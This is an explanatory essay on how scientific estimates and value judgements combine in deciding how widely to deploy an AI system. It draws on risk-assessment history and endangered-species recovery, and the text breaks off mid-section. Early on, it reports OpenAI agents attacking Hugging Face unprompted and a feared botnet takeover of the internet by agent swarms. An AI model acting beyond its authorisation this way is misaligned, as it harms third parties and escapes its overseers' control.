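# Science and Value Judgement in Deciding How Far an AI System May Be Deployed

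## What has to be decided before an AI system is deployed?

Before a company releases an AI system, someone has to decide how far to release it, including who may use it, for what, and with which protections. That decision depends partly on facts, such as how likely the system is to help a criminal break into a bank. It also depends on value judgements about what is good, fair or tolerable, such as how high that likelihood may be before the company should hold the system back. Evidence can inform these judgements but not settle them. Officials have combined facts and value judgements in this way for decades when declaring an endangered species recovered or setting a limit for a pollutant.

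### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since the summer. The second was an incident at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

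Amodei asked companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outside evaluators with employee-level access confirm that they had done so, but he did not ask them to stop training models. He also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and that not building it would deprive humanity of such benefits.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly agreed on 12 September and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Three weeks later, Politico published an interview in which Altman explained where the two companies still differed. He said OpenAI believes that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits and of people's agency. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world must accept AI’s ‘bad things’*, reported a qualification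 that many of the angrier reactions left out. Altman would accept "bounded risks" that people understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk". He counted hacks and scams among the acceptable risks, and a serious loss of control over AI among the unacceptable ones.

He argued that people would do orders of magnitude more good than harm with the technology, and that the alternative was for "a single lab in San Francisco" to keep it and "dole out the benefits". The Business Times' *‘Should accept some bad things happening’* quotes him as calling that a completely unacceptable trade-off.

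Amodei had not proposed anything of the kind. Besides the slower pace, he wants a regulator, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, that could require tests of a model and block or reverse its release. Anthropic replied to Altman that its regulatory proposals cover only the most advanced models, according to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν (OpenAI) στο POLITICO*, a Greek account of the interview. According to the same account, OpenAI's lobbyists had recently backed a proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require leading AI companies to admit outside safety evaluators. The two men were therefore closer on policy than their quarrel suggests.

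The critics mostly said little about the policy and asked who had given Altman the choice. International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI* quotes Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, as saying that nobody had elected Altman "to make that decision for us". Cybernews' *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash* reports the same objection from JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether the bad things meant tens of millions of lost jobs, a surveillance state or mass extinction. Altman had already ruled out mass extinction. The other two fall somewhere between a scam and a catastrophe, and he had not said whether he would accept them. The pollster Adam Carlson, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026), thought the remark would sound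 insane to anyone who does not stand to gain from faster AI.

Much of this dispute is about facts, such as whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, whether delaying a year or two would make models much safer, and how many frauds and cures would follow a wide release. Evidence bears on all of these questions, though it is thin at present. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* cites an estimate from the AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The article does not give a period for the estimate, so it is hard to compare with Amodei's six to twelve months. The estimate also depends heavily on the definition of catastrophe, which would include Amodei's botnet even if it killed no one.

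The rest of the dispute is about values, and agreeing on the numbers would not settle it. Suppose everyone accepted that a certain release would lead to 10,000 more victims of fraud each year and to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives. Altman could still call that a good trade, and DeSantis could still answer that the victims never agreed to it. Measuring "orders of magnitude more good" would require a common scale for a cured patient and an emptied bank account, and even then the total would not show who was cured and who lost money. A forecast of hacks and scams also cannot settle how much safety to give up for the sake of agency. Altman thinks that people have a claim to power over their own future and that shutting them out in the name of safety would be a harm in itself.

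### Deployment scope

A company deciding whether to release an AI system also has to decide how far to release it. This deployment scope covers who the system is released to, for which tasks, with what autonomy and access, and under what safeguards. The company can set most of these separately.

| Dimension | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The developer's own staff | Anyone with an internet connection |
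| Tasks | One named use, such as checking proofs | Whatever the user asks for |
| Autonomy | A person approves each action | The system works alone for days |
| Access | No network and no outside tools | Email, payments, other firms' servers |
| Weights | Closed: the developer runs the model | Open: anyone can download the model |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring, identity checks | None |

The row on weights refers to the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that keeps them closed can change every other setting later or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, users can remove the safeguards and connect any tools they like, and nobody can recall the copies. Amodei wants a regulator with the power to reverse a release, but it could do little about a model with open weights.

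A debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI shows that there are options between full release and no release. In November, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that staff at both companies doubted whether anyone could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted training to stop. Others were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions another option, letting outsiders reach the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

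Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since Axios links it to unreleased models. The public had no access to them, so the scope in the first row of the table was about as narrow as it can be. But the agents had enough autonomy and access to other people's computers to carry out the attack.

A description of an AI system as "safe" is incomplete until it specifies the scope of deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in ten million ends in serious harm. If a thousand employees each run a hundred tasks a day, there will be one such harm every hundred days on average. If a hundred million members of the public each run ten tasks a day on the same model, there will be a hundred a day. In reality the rate per task would change too, because a wider public includes people who want to do harm. *Risk thresholds for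 frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the danger from a model depends on what it can do, how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use it, and how well society has prepared.

Narrowing the scope also blocks beneficial uses. The same ability may help a chemist find a new medicine and a terrorist find a new toxin, and a company that keeps out the terrorist by admitting only selected laboratories also keeps out most chemists. Altman's complaint has some force here, because somebody has to choose the laboratories.

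### Risk, and several kinds of limit

Koessler and colleagues follow technical standards in defining risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 10% chance of 100 deaths both come to ten expected deaths. Regulators who set limits on deaths more often specify several pairs of likelihood and severity, which lets them be stricter about one large disaster than about many small accidents with the same expected number of deaths. This definition of risk leaves out benefits, which are considered when someone decides how much risk to accept.

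Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are in place. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants, to bring residual risk to a level that is "judged to be acceptable". That phrase does not define how much risk is acceptable.

An acceptance criterion is a rule for when people may take a risk. It need not contain a number. For example, one rule allows a risk if the people exposed to it have consented, and another allows it if the operator uses the best available technology. Debates about AI mostly concern thresholds. There are three kinds, which are easy to confuse because each looks like a line that a model might cross.

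A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer must then evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Koessler and colleagues do not regard this threshold as an acceptance criterion. A model above it may be harmless, but the threshold identifies models that deserve a closer look. A major advantage is that anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds it, even before training ends.

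A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers extra safeguards or blocks release. An example is the ability to give a novice working instructions for obtaining a biological weapon. The leading companies have written such thresholds into their safety frameworks.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a threshold with the numbers left blank, under which a system must not add more than Y percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage. This threshold limits marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. Here the baseline is the damage that criminals would do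 without the system.

Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm, which is what people care about. Estimates of harm are, in the words of Koessler and colleagues, "still highly unreliable". Ability is easier to measure than harm and more closely related to it than computation is. They therefore advise using a risk threshold and an ability threshold together. A company or regulator first states how much risk is too much. It then draws up a risk model, which is a map of the paths from an ability to a harm, and works backwards to find the ability at which the risk would pass the limit. Finally, it tests the system for that ability.

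Basing capability thresholds on risk can keep them from being too strict. Koessler and colleagues found that in 2024 companies were setting these thresholds mainly by asking whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, with little attention to how likely the harm was. Harm may be unlikely because malicious people have no access to the model or because society has built up its defences.

### From a named harm to a decision

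In its simplest form, a deployment decision has four steps. People identify the harms the system might cause and estimate how likely and how severe each would be, for a particular scope and with particular safeguards. They compare the estimates with a limit, then release, restrict or withhold the system.

Suppose a company has a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and its limit is a one in 1,000 chance per year that the model enables a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. (All the figures here are made up.) The company first considers releasing the model to the general public with no special protections and estimates the chance at one in 200, five times the limit. It adds identity checks and monitoring, which lowers the estimate to one in 600, still too high. It then considers a narrower scope, in which only vetted security firms may use the model, and estimates the chance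 at one in 2,000, so it can release the model on those terms. If no scope outside the company had met the limit, the company would have withheld the model, but it would still have had to go through the same steps for use by its own staff, because internal use is a scope too.

Once a company has seen a risk estimate, it has a strong incentive to decide that the estimate is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds partly because they fix the limit in advance. But a company facing a fixed limit may be tempted to produce an estimate low enough to pass. Comparing the estimate with the limit is the obvious place for a value judgement, though perhaps not the only one.

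A company that never writes down a limit on risk still accepts some level of risk each time it releases a system. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a developer that deploys a system and so accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone obtains a biological weapon with the system's help, though the developer may never have worked out that figure. As of 2024, Koessler and colleagues could find no leading AI company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

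Altman's rule from the Politico interview is an unwritten acceptance criterion. It separates harms by severity but not by likelihood. Taken literally, refusing to accept catastrophic risk means requiring its likelihood to be zero, so a developer that saw any chance of losing control of a model could never release it. If he meant that the chance must be very small, the rule needs a number, which it does not yet have. Amodei's proposal has a similar gap. His evaluators would confirm that a company took "adequate time" to make a model safe, which they can do only against some standard of adequacy. He leaves the common standards to a later step, in which companies in democratic countries would agree on them with their governments' help.

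## Can measuring a risk be kept apart from judging it acceptable?

Amodei's proposal splits a release decision between outside evaluators, who examine the model, and the companies and governments that set the standard. Chemical regulators have long divided the work in roughly this way, with experts estimating a risk and officials deciding whether to accept it. The division assumes that the experts can do their part without making value judgements. Philosophers and regulators have argued about that assumption since around 1950.

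### The case for separation

The oldest argument for separating the two comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Suppose a model adds a one-in-600 chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Deciding whether to release it also requires a premise about what ought to be done, for example that no company should impose a chance above one in 1,000. Tests can help estimate the chance of an attack, but they cannot establish that premise.

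Hume's logical point shows that a risk estimate never amounts to a decision, but it does not settle whether anyone can make the estimate without also making value judgements.

William Lowrance, an American writer on science policy, applied the distinction to safety in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976). He called a thing safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. On this definition scientists can measure risk, but nobody can measure safety, because calling something safe includes a judgement about which risks are acceptable. Few buyers today would call a 1955 car without seat belts safe, even if it protects its driver as well as it did when it was new.

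The National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which American regulators call the Red Book, advised them to distinguish risk assessment from risk management. Congress had asked for the study during bitter controversy over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The report defined risk assessment as the use of facts to work out how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. An assessor finds out whether a chemical causes a given illness, how the chance of illness rises with the dose, and how much of the chemical people take in, then combines the answers into a description of the risk and its uncertainty. In risk management, officials decide what to do about the risk, weighing the assessment alongside costs, engineering and politics.

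The committee wanted a clear conceptual distinction between the two, largely to protect trust. If people suspect that an agency's wish to ban or allow a chemical has shaped its estimate of the danger, they may distrust both the estimate and the decision. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took a stricter position in the same year. Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991) quotes him as saying that risk assessment "must be based on scientific evidence and scientific consensus only".

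Another argument for keeping the two apart is democratic, and *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) puts it first. Elected institutions should choose a society's goals, and they cannot do so if a few experts have already built their own goals into the findings. DeSantis's complaint that nobody had elected Altman would apply equally to an evaluator whose private views about progress had influenced a risk estimate.

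### Choices inside the estimate

The Red Book's committee did not share Ruckelshaus's confidence. It found that an assessor has to choose between different ways of drawing a conclusion at 25 points in the first step of an assessment and 13 in the second. Many of these choices have no definitive scientific answer.

One of its examples is dimethylnitrosamine, a chemical that causes cancer in rats. An experiment of practical size can detect tumours only at fairly high doses, so researchers need a mathematical model to estimate the effects of much smaller doses. An earlier report had applied three models to one experiment to estimate the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The one-hit model, in which a single event in a cell can start a tumour, gave 0.03 parts per billion. The multistage model gave 0.04, and the multihit model, in which a tumour needs several such events, gave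 2.7. A regulator aiming at one case in a million would permit 90 times as much of the chemical under the multihit model as under the one-hit model. The choice of method for converting doses from animals to humans can change the calculated risk by a further factor of up to 35.

When the science does not favour one option, an assessor may pick the most cautious one to protect the public. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and noted that the people making them may not see them as policy. A scientist may regard relying on the most sensitive strain of rat as scientific judgement, while an official sees it as a decision about how cautious to be.

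An agency can be equally cautious about every chemical, or it can save its cautious assumptions for the chemicals it already wants to ban. To discourage the second practice, the National Academies' Red Book recommended guidelines that fix the choices in advance for all chemicals, written assessments that explain each choice, and review by outside scientists. It did not recommend moving assessors into a separate organisation. It reported that a survey of agencies produced no clear evidence that such separation kept policy out of the estimates. Separation might also prevent officials from learning how weak the evidence behind an estimate was.

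Better data would remove some of these choices, but some data cannot be collected in practice. *Science and Trans-Science* (Weinberg, 1972) calls questions of fact "trans-scientific" if they can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer them. Alvin Weinberg was a nuclear physicist, and his main example was radiation. He considered a dose of 150 millirems, a little less than the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies then accepted for the public. If the effect is proportional to the dose, this should raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Confirming that directly at the 95% confidence level would take about eight billion mice.

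The risk of a rare disaster is no easier to measure. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by combining the failure rates of individual parts, and got figures such as one in ten million per reactor per year. But they could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail, and to check the figure by experience they would have had to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Amodei's botnet raises the same difficulty. Evaluators can watch what agents do in a simulated network, but they cannot run the coming year thousands of times to count how often a takeover happens.

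Harvey Brooks, a physicist who also wrote on science policy, found the idea useful but too broad. In a letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, he pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters in a young field such as AI evaluation, where a question that is a matter of opinion today may be measurable with a better test within a year or two.

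Weinberg still saw a large role for experts. They agreed that, without further protection, a certain type of reactor would suffer a catastrophe if all its safety rods failed just as the turbine shut down, but they disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together. Weinberg wanted scientists to say openly where their knowledge stopped, and he favoured formal hearings with cross-examination for questions beyond that point. He thought the scientists quarrelling over low-level radiation had failed in this duty, because neither side would admit that nobody could resolve the question.

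### How sure is sure enough?

Even with good data, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make this decision as part of their work, because they accept or reject hypotheses that evidence can never completely prove. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than a factory inspector should be that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

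Richard Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wanted to know why they had thought that probability high enough, and whether they had ever asked themselves how high it needed to be. The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

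A simple rule shows exactly how the cost of a mistake affects the evidence required. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that an AI system is harmful. Let c1 be the cost of releasing a harmful system. Let c2 be the cost of withholding a harmless one, including the cures and other benefits that people would go without. Releasing the system then has an expected cost of p × c1, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c2. Release is the better choice when

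p × c1 < (1 − p) × c2,

which rearranges to

p < c2 / (c1 + c2).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 1/2. If wrongful release is 99 times as bad as wrongful withholding, the limit is 1/100. Only the ratio matters, so people can use the rule without measuring how bad either mistake is on its own, as long as they can say how much worse one is than the other. Suppose evaluators have put p at 4%.

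| Cost of wrongful release compared with wrongful withholding | Release only if p is below | Decision at p = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1/2 | Release |
| 9 to 1 | 1/10 | Release |
| 99 to 1 | 1/100 | Withhold |
| 999 to 1 | 1/1,000 | Withhold |

Four people who each held one of these ratios could agree on every fact and still split two against two, because the decision changes at a ratio of 24 to 1. Further evidence might end their dispute without bringing their values any closer. If new tests brought p below 1 in 1,000, all four would release the system, and if p rose above 1 in 2, all four would withhold it.

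The rule simplifies by treating harm as all or nothing and adding up losses without regard to who bears them. It also allows only two actions, whereas Amodei wants companies to have a third option, to wait and learn more.

### Reporting a probability and leaving the rest to others

The rule may seem to separate facts from values, because p and the costs enter it separately. Evaluators could supply the probability and officials the costs. Jeffrey (1956) defended this division in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, starting from Rudner's own premises. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis means weighing how serious a mistake would be, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, since they cannot know every way people will use them.

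He gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus, which a doctor wants to give to children and a vet to pet monkeys. The evidence that the batch is clean might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, in which case a scientist who declares it either clean or contaminated will fail one of them. A scientist who instead reports a single probability that it is contaminated lets each of them weigh the consequences of being wrong.

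This fits AI well, because a hospital and a games studio may want to use the same model. An evaluator who declares it safe has decided for both of them how bad one kind of error is compared with another. If the evaluator instead reports how likely each kind of failure is, the hospital can be stricter than the studio.

Rudner had foreseen this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, and must have judged the evidence sufficient for that. Richard Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's business to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. This is fairly convincing as an account of belief, since a skater can be confident that the ice will hold without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. But Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view,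 and he admitted that the difficulties might be fatal. His view also needed a satisfactory theory of probability, and it did not resemble science as people know it, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, without giving their probability.

Jeffrey's answer is weaker as a description of how a laboratory produces a number. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) examines the decisions researchers make long before they have a result to report, and takes its examples from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had given rats dioxin for two years, and regulators relied on it heavily in setting limits. The main evidence was slides of liver tissue from female rats, about 50 at each dose.

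Pathologists have examined those slides at least three times. Dow's own team went first, followed by an expert working for the EPA in 1980 and seven pathologists in 1990, at the paper industry's request. The three readings produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists could not agree, so they voted and treated four out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its regulation after their reading.

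A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Classing them all as cancers protects the public better but may burden industry needlessly. Researchers often deal with this kind of problem by hiding from the pathologists which dose each animal received. That could not fully work here because the livers from the two higher-dose groups, which had most of the borderline growths, showed visible signs of poisoning.

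Douglas found the same trade-off in the choice of a statistical test. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Researchers can reduce both kinds of error only with a larger or better experiment, and a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

Interpreting the results involved another choice. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of cancer, which might mean that small doses are harmless. But with 50 animals in a group, the study could not have detected one extra cancer per hundred rats, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe threshold set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that assumed none, such as the United States.

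All of these choices come before anyone reports a probability. An official who receives only the final figure cannot reclassify the borderline slides by weighing false positives and false negatives differently, and may not know that any slides were borderline. Evaluators of AI models face comparable choices when they design and score their tests. Douglas, however, limits the role of values. The consequences of a mistake may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they are not evidence, so wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is.

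### Hedged findings

Gregor Betz grants that scientists face such choices whenever they have to state a plain result, such as "dioxin has a safe threshold", but he replies that they do not have to state one. They can repeat the calculation with each model, vary the strictness of the statistical test and report the whole range of answers. They can also make a finding conditional and say what follows if there is no threshold. In the dioxin case, an official would then see that the threshold assumption changes the limit a hundredfold, and could decide how cautious to be.

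Betz takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his model. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge and suggests a kind of statement for each. Scientists who understand a process poorly say so. When they know more, they may give a direction of change, an order of magnitude or a range. They give a full probability distribution only when they have the best evidence.

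Douglas had already objected, in a 2009 book, that scientists must still make a value judgement when they decide whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz replies that they can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that coal burns, and that nobody asks advisers to weigh the moral consequences of being wrong about a claim that secure.

Betz is probably right that a weak enough claim always exists, but it may be of little use. "This model might help someone carry out a major cyberattack" is close to certain for any capable model, and it does not help a company choose between releasing the model to the public and releasing it to vetted security firms. Betz points out that officials can use even bare possibilities when they reason about the worst case, but they need more than that to compare two options that both have a bad worst case. An adviser who offers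 a narrower range of possibilities is more likely to be wrong, and deciding how far to narrow it means deciding how much error other people should bear. Katie Steele argues similarly in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers cannot escape value judgements. Her reasons are pragmatic and include the form in which advisers have to communicate their results.

Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time, money or ability to identify every uncertainty, and he presents freedom from values as an ideal to approach. This is good practical advice, because a report that gives the results of all three slide readings leaves much less of the decision to the pathologists than a report that gives only one.

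### The separation that survives

*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by another committee of the National Research Council, proposed alternating between analysis, which answers questions of fact by systematic methods, and deliberation, in which officials, experts and the people affected discuss which questions to ask and what the answers mean. It rejected the idea that analysts should finish their work first and then summarise it for the people who decide. The people affected should take part from the start, when the analysts are still working out what to study. If families near a waste site worry mostly about birth defects and the analysts have counted only cancers, the families won't learn what they wanted to know, however accurate the count is.

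Although public involvement of any kind takes time and can spread confusion, Weinberg thought it had made American nuclear reactors safer. The Soviet public had no say, and until shortly before he wrote, Soviet engineers built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells, the outer structures meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. They considered such an accident incredible. American engineers, who worked under much more public scrutiny, had added one safety system after another.

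Ruckelshaus's strict separation is hard to defend after the dioxin studies. A weaker separation is still workable, in which the people who estimate a risk do not decide whether it is acceptable. When they cannot avoid a value choice in making the estimate, they follow rules that a publicly accountable body has set in advance. Where no rule applies, they show how a different choice would change the result. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, similarly argues that scientists should minimise the influence of such values when they accept or reject claims, even if they cannot exclude it.

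*Values, Bias and Replicability* (Sikorski 2024) gives a good reason not to loosen the separation further. It argues that anyone who lets moral or political values help to justify a scientific result must also accept some practices that most scientists condemn, such as bias in favour of whoever paid for the study. Douglas could answer that a funder's wishes are not evidence, but in practice those wishes can be hard to distinguish from legitimate considerations. A company eager to launch a model can describe its eagerness as concern for the people who would benefit from it, and their loss if it is withheld is a legitimate part of c2. An outsider who sees only the finished estimate cannot tell which motive shaped it. If a public body had set the cost ratio before testing began, the company's evaluators would have to apply it or explain why they had used another.

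## How is it decided that an endangered species has recovered?

Since 1973, the US Endangered Species Act has protected animals and plants that are at risk of dying out, mainly by making it illegal to kill or harm them. The Interior Department's Fish and Wildlife Service decides which land species belong on the protected list and when a species has recovered enough to come off it. The Service may not consider cost in either decision, whereas officials who regulate a chemical weigh its danger against the cost of restricting it. Once a species is off the list, the states decide how to manage it and may allow hunting.

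### What the Act leaves open

Under the Act, an endangered species is one "in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant portion of its range". A threatened species is one likely to become endangered within the foreseeable future. A species has recovered when it fits neither description, and officials must judge this "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available".

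Congress added the word "solely" to the law about a decade after passing it, as Carroll, Lacy and colleagues (2019) explain in *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis*. Lawmakers feared that officials who considered economic costs would declare a species recovered while there were still too few animals for the species to last.

A biologist trying to apply the definition will find gaps in it. Every species has some chance of dying out, and the Act does not specify whether a chance of 1% or 10% amounts to "danger". It also sets no time period, though a 1% chance of extinction within ten years is far worse than a 1% chance within a thousand. It does not define how much of a species' range is "significant", or whether the range includes places where the species used to live.

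Whether the grey wolf has recovered depends heavily on what "range" means. Settlers and government hunters had removed wolves from an estimated 95% of their historical range in the 48 contiguous states by the time federal protection began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump moves to allow ranchers and hunters to kill gray wolves* (2026). Their numbers then rose from about 1,000 to more than 6,000 by 2020. Wolves are doing well in much of their range if that means the land where they live now, but they are still missing from most of it if it means the land where they once lived.

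### Specifying danger and testing for it

Vucetich, Nelson and Phillips (2006), in *The normative dimension and legal meaning of endangered and recovery*, divide the question of recovery into two parts. The first is to specify the conditions under which a species counts as endangered, which is largely a value judgement because it means deciding which risks of extinction are acceptable. The second is to find out whether a species meets those conditions, which is a job for science.

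They think Congress did much of the first part by including the phrase "a significant portion of its range" in the Act. On their reading, wolves have not legally recovered if they are almost certain to survive in Minnesota but are gone from most of the country. They conclude that most recovery efforts are grossly inadequate and that many unlisted species meet the legal definition of endangered or threatened. An official can accept their division of the question without accepting that reading, because the Act says "is in danger" and a species arguably cannot be in danger in a place it left a century ago.

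George Wilhere, a biologist at Washington state's wildlife department, thinks his profession often overlooks the value judgement. In *The How-Much-Is-Enough Myth*, he criticises the belief that science alone can show how much conservation a species needs. Biologists often express the answer as a minimum viable population, the smallest population with a probability p of surviving for T years. No action can raise p to 1, so choosing p means choosing how much risk to accept. Field data cannot show whether p should be 0.99, 0.95 or 0.50.

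Biologists usually set p at 0.90 or 0.95. Few explain why, but the team behind one study of the Yellowstone region admitted choosing conservation targets that they "felt comfortable with". Wilhere praises their candour and points out that many other researchers rely on similar feelings without admitting it. In an informal experiment, about 1,250 college students were asked how much extinction risk they would accept, and nearly all chose the same two values. Wilhere gives this agreement little weight because neither group had to bear the consequences of its choice.

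Protecting a species can be very expensive, and the cost rises steeply as its survival becomes more certain. One study estimated that raising the northern spotted owl's chance of surviving 150 years from 90% to 91% would cost $1.4 billion, and that raising it from 94% to 95% would cost $3.8 billion. For the San Joaquin kit fox, each unit of risk reduction cost about 30 times as much when its chance of survival was 98.5% as when it was 92.5%. Some people would pay these sums, while others would rather spend the money on hospitals.

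Wilhere's remedy resembles Betz's advice to report a range of answers. Wilhere says biologists should calculate the population needed at several values of p and T, including values that make them uncomfortable, and work with economists to estimate the cost of each. They are free to campaign for the safest option, but should do so outside the assessment.

### How a viability analysis works

Biologists usually estimate a species' chance of survival with a population viability analysis. They first use field data to estimate how many young the animals produce, how many animals survive each year, and how much both rates vary from year to year. They then build a model that calculates next year's population from this year's. The model may include the effects of limited habitat, disease, hunting and inbreeding.

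A computer runs the model thousands of times over a chosen period, often 100 years, with good and bad years falling at random. If the population dies out in 300 of 10,000 runs, the estimated chance of extinction is 3%. To find a minimum viable population, the biologists repeat this with different starting populations until they find the smallest one that keeps the chance of extinction within a chosen limit. The birth and death rates come from observation, but somebody has to choose the period and the limit.

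A simple model shows how much depends on the limit. Let N be the number of animals today. Each year the natural logarithm of the population changes by a random amount with mean μ and variance σ². If μ is above 0, the population tends to grow, though a run of bad years could still wipe it out. Suppose the population counts as extinct when it falls to one animal, when its logarithm is 0.

Let h(x) be the chance that this ever happens to a population whose logarithm is now x. The chance today must equal the average of the chances after the next small change, and for very small changes this condition becomes

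μh′(x) + (σ²/2)h″(x) = 0.

A population already down to one animal has h(0) = 1, and for an extremely large population h(x) approaches 0. The solution that fits both facts is h(x) = e^(−2μx/σ²). Since x is the logarithm of N,

chance of ever falling from N to 1 = N^(−2μ/σ²).

If μ = 0.01 and σ² = 0.04, the population grows by about 1% in a typical year, but in roughly one year out of three it either shrinks by more than 17% or grows by more than 23%. The exponent is −2 × 0.01 / 0.04 = −1/2, so the chance of extinction is 1/√N. With 100 animals, it is 10%. Someone who will tolerate a 5% chance would require a population of 400, and someone who will tolerate only 1% would require 10,000, which is 25 times as many.

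Factual mistakes also matter. The table shows how many animals are needed if μ stays at 0.01 and the variance is slightly lower or higher.

| Tolerated chance of extinction | σ² = 0.03 | σ² = 0.04 | σ² = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 100 | 317 |
| 5% | 90 | 400 | 1,789 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Two biologists who both accept a 5% chance of extinction would differ twentyfold in the population they required for recovery if one estimated the variance at 0.03 and the other at 0.05. More years of counting would bring their variance estimates closer together, but the average growth rate, μ, is much harder to estimate. After 25 years of perfect counts, its standard error would be 0.2/√25 = 0.04, which is four times μ, so the biologists could not be sure that the population tended to grow. Reducing the error to half of μ would take 1,600 years. Weinberg called questions of this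 kind trans-scientific.

The formula is too crude to set a target for a real species. It lets the population grow without limit, whereas real land can feed only so many animals. With a ceiling on numbers, a population in this kind of model is certain to die out eventually, so its chance of extinction is meaningful only over a stated period. The formula also treats μ and σ² as fixed, although a new hunting law or a warmer climate could change them. It ignores epidemics, inbreeding and the chance that every pup in a small group is male, all of which make extinction more likely. It also ignores the possibility that biologists will bring in animals from elsewhere, which would reduce the risk. Full viability analyses deal with many of these points, but each addition requires more data or another assumption.

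### Two targets for the Mexican wolf

The Mexican wolf is a subspecies of the grey wolf that had vanished from the wild by the 1980s. Biologists began releasing wolves in the American Southwest in 1998, all of them descended from seven captive animals. The Service has twice used viability analysis to work out how many wolves would be enough for recovery.

In 2013 a team of scientists convened by the Service drafted a target of 750 wolves in the United States, spread over several linked populations. Prominent politicians in the south-western states objected, and the Service shelved the draft. State representatives had a larger part in the next attempt in 2017, which produced a target of 320 wolves in a smaller area. Both teams used similar data and methods.

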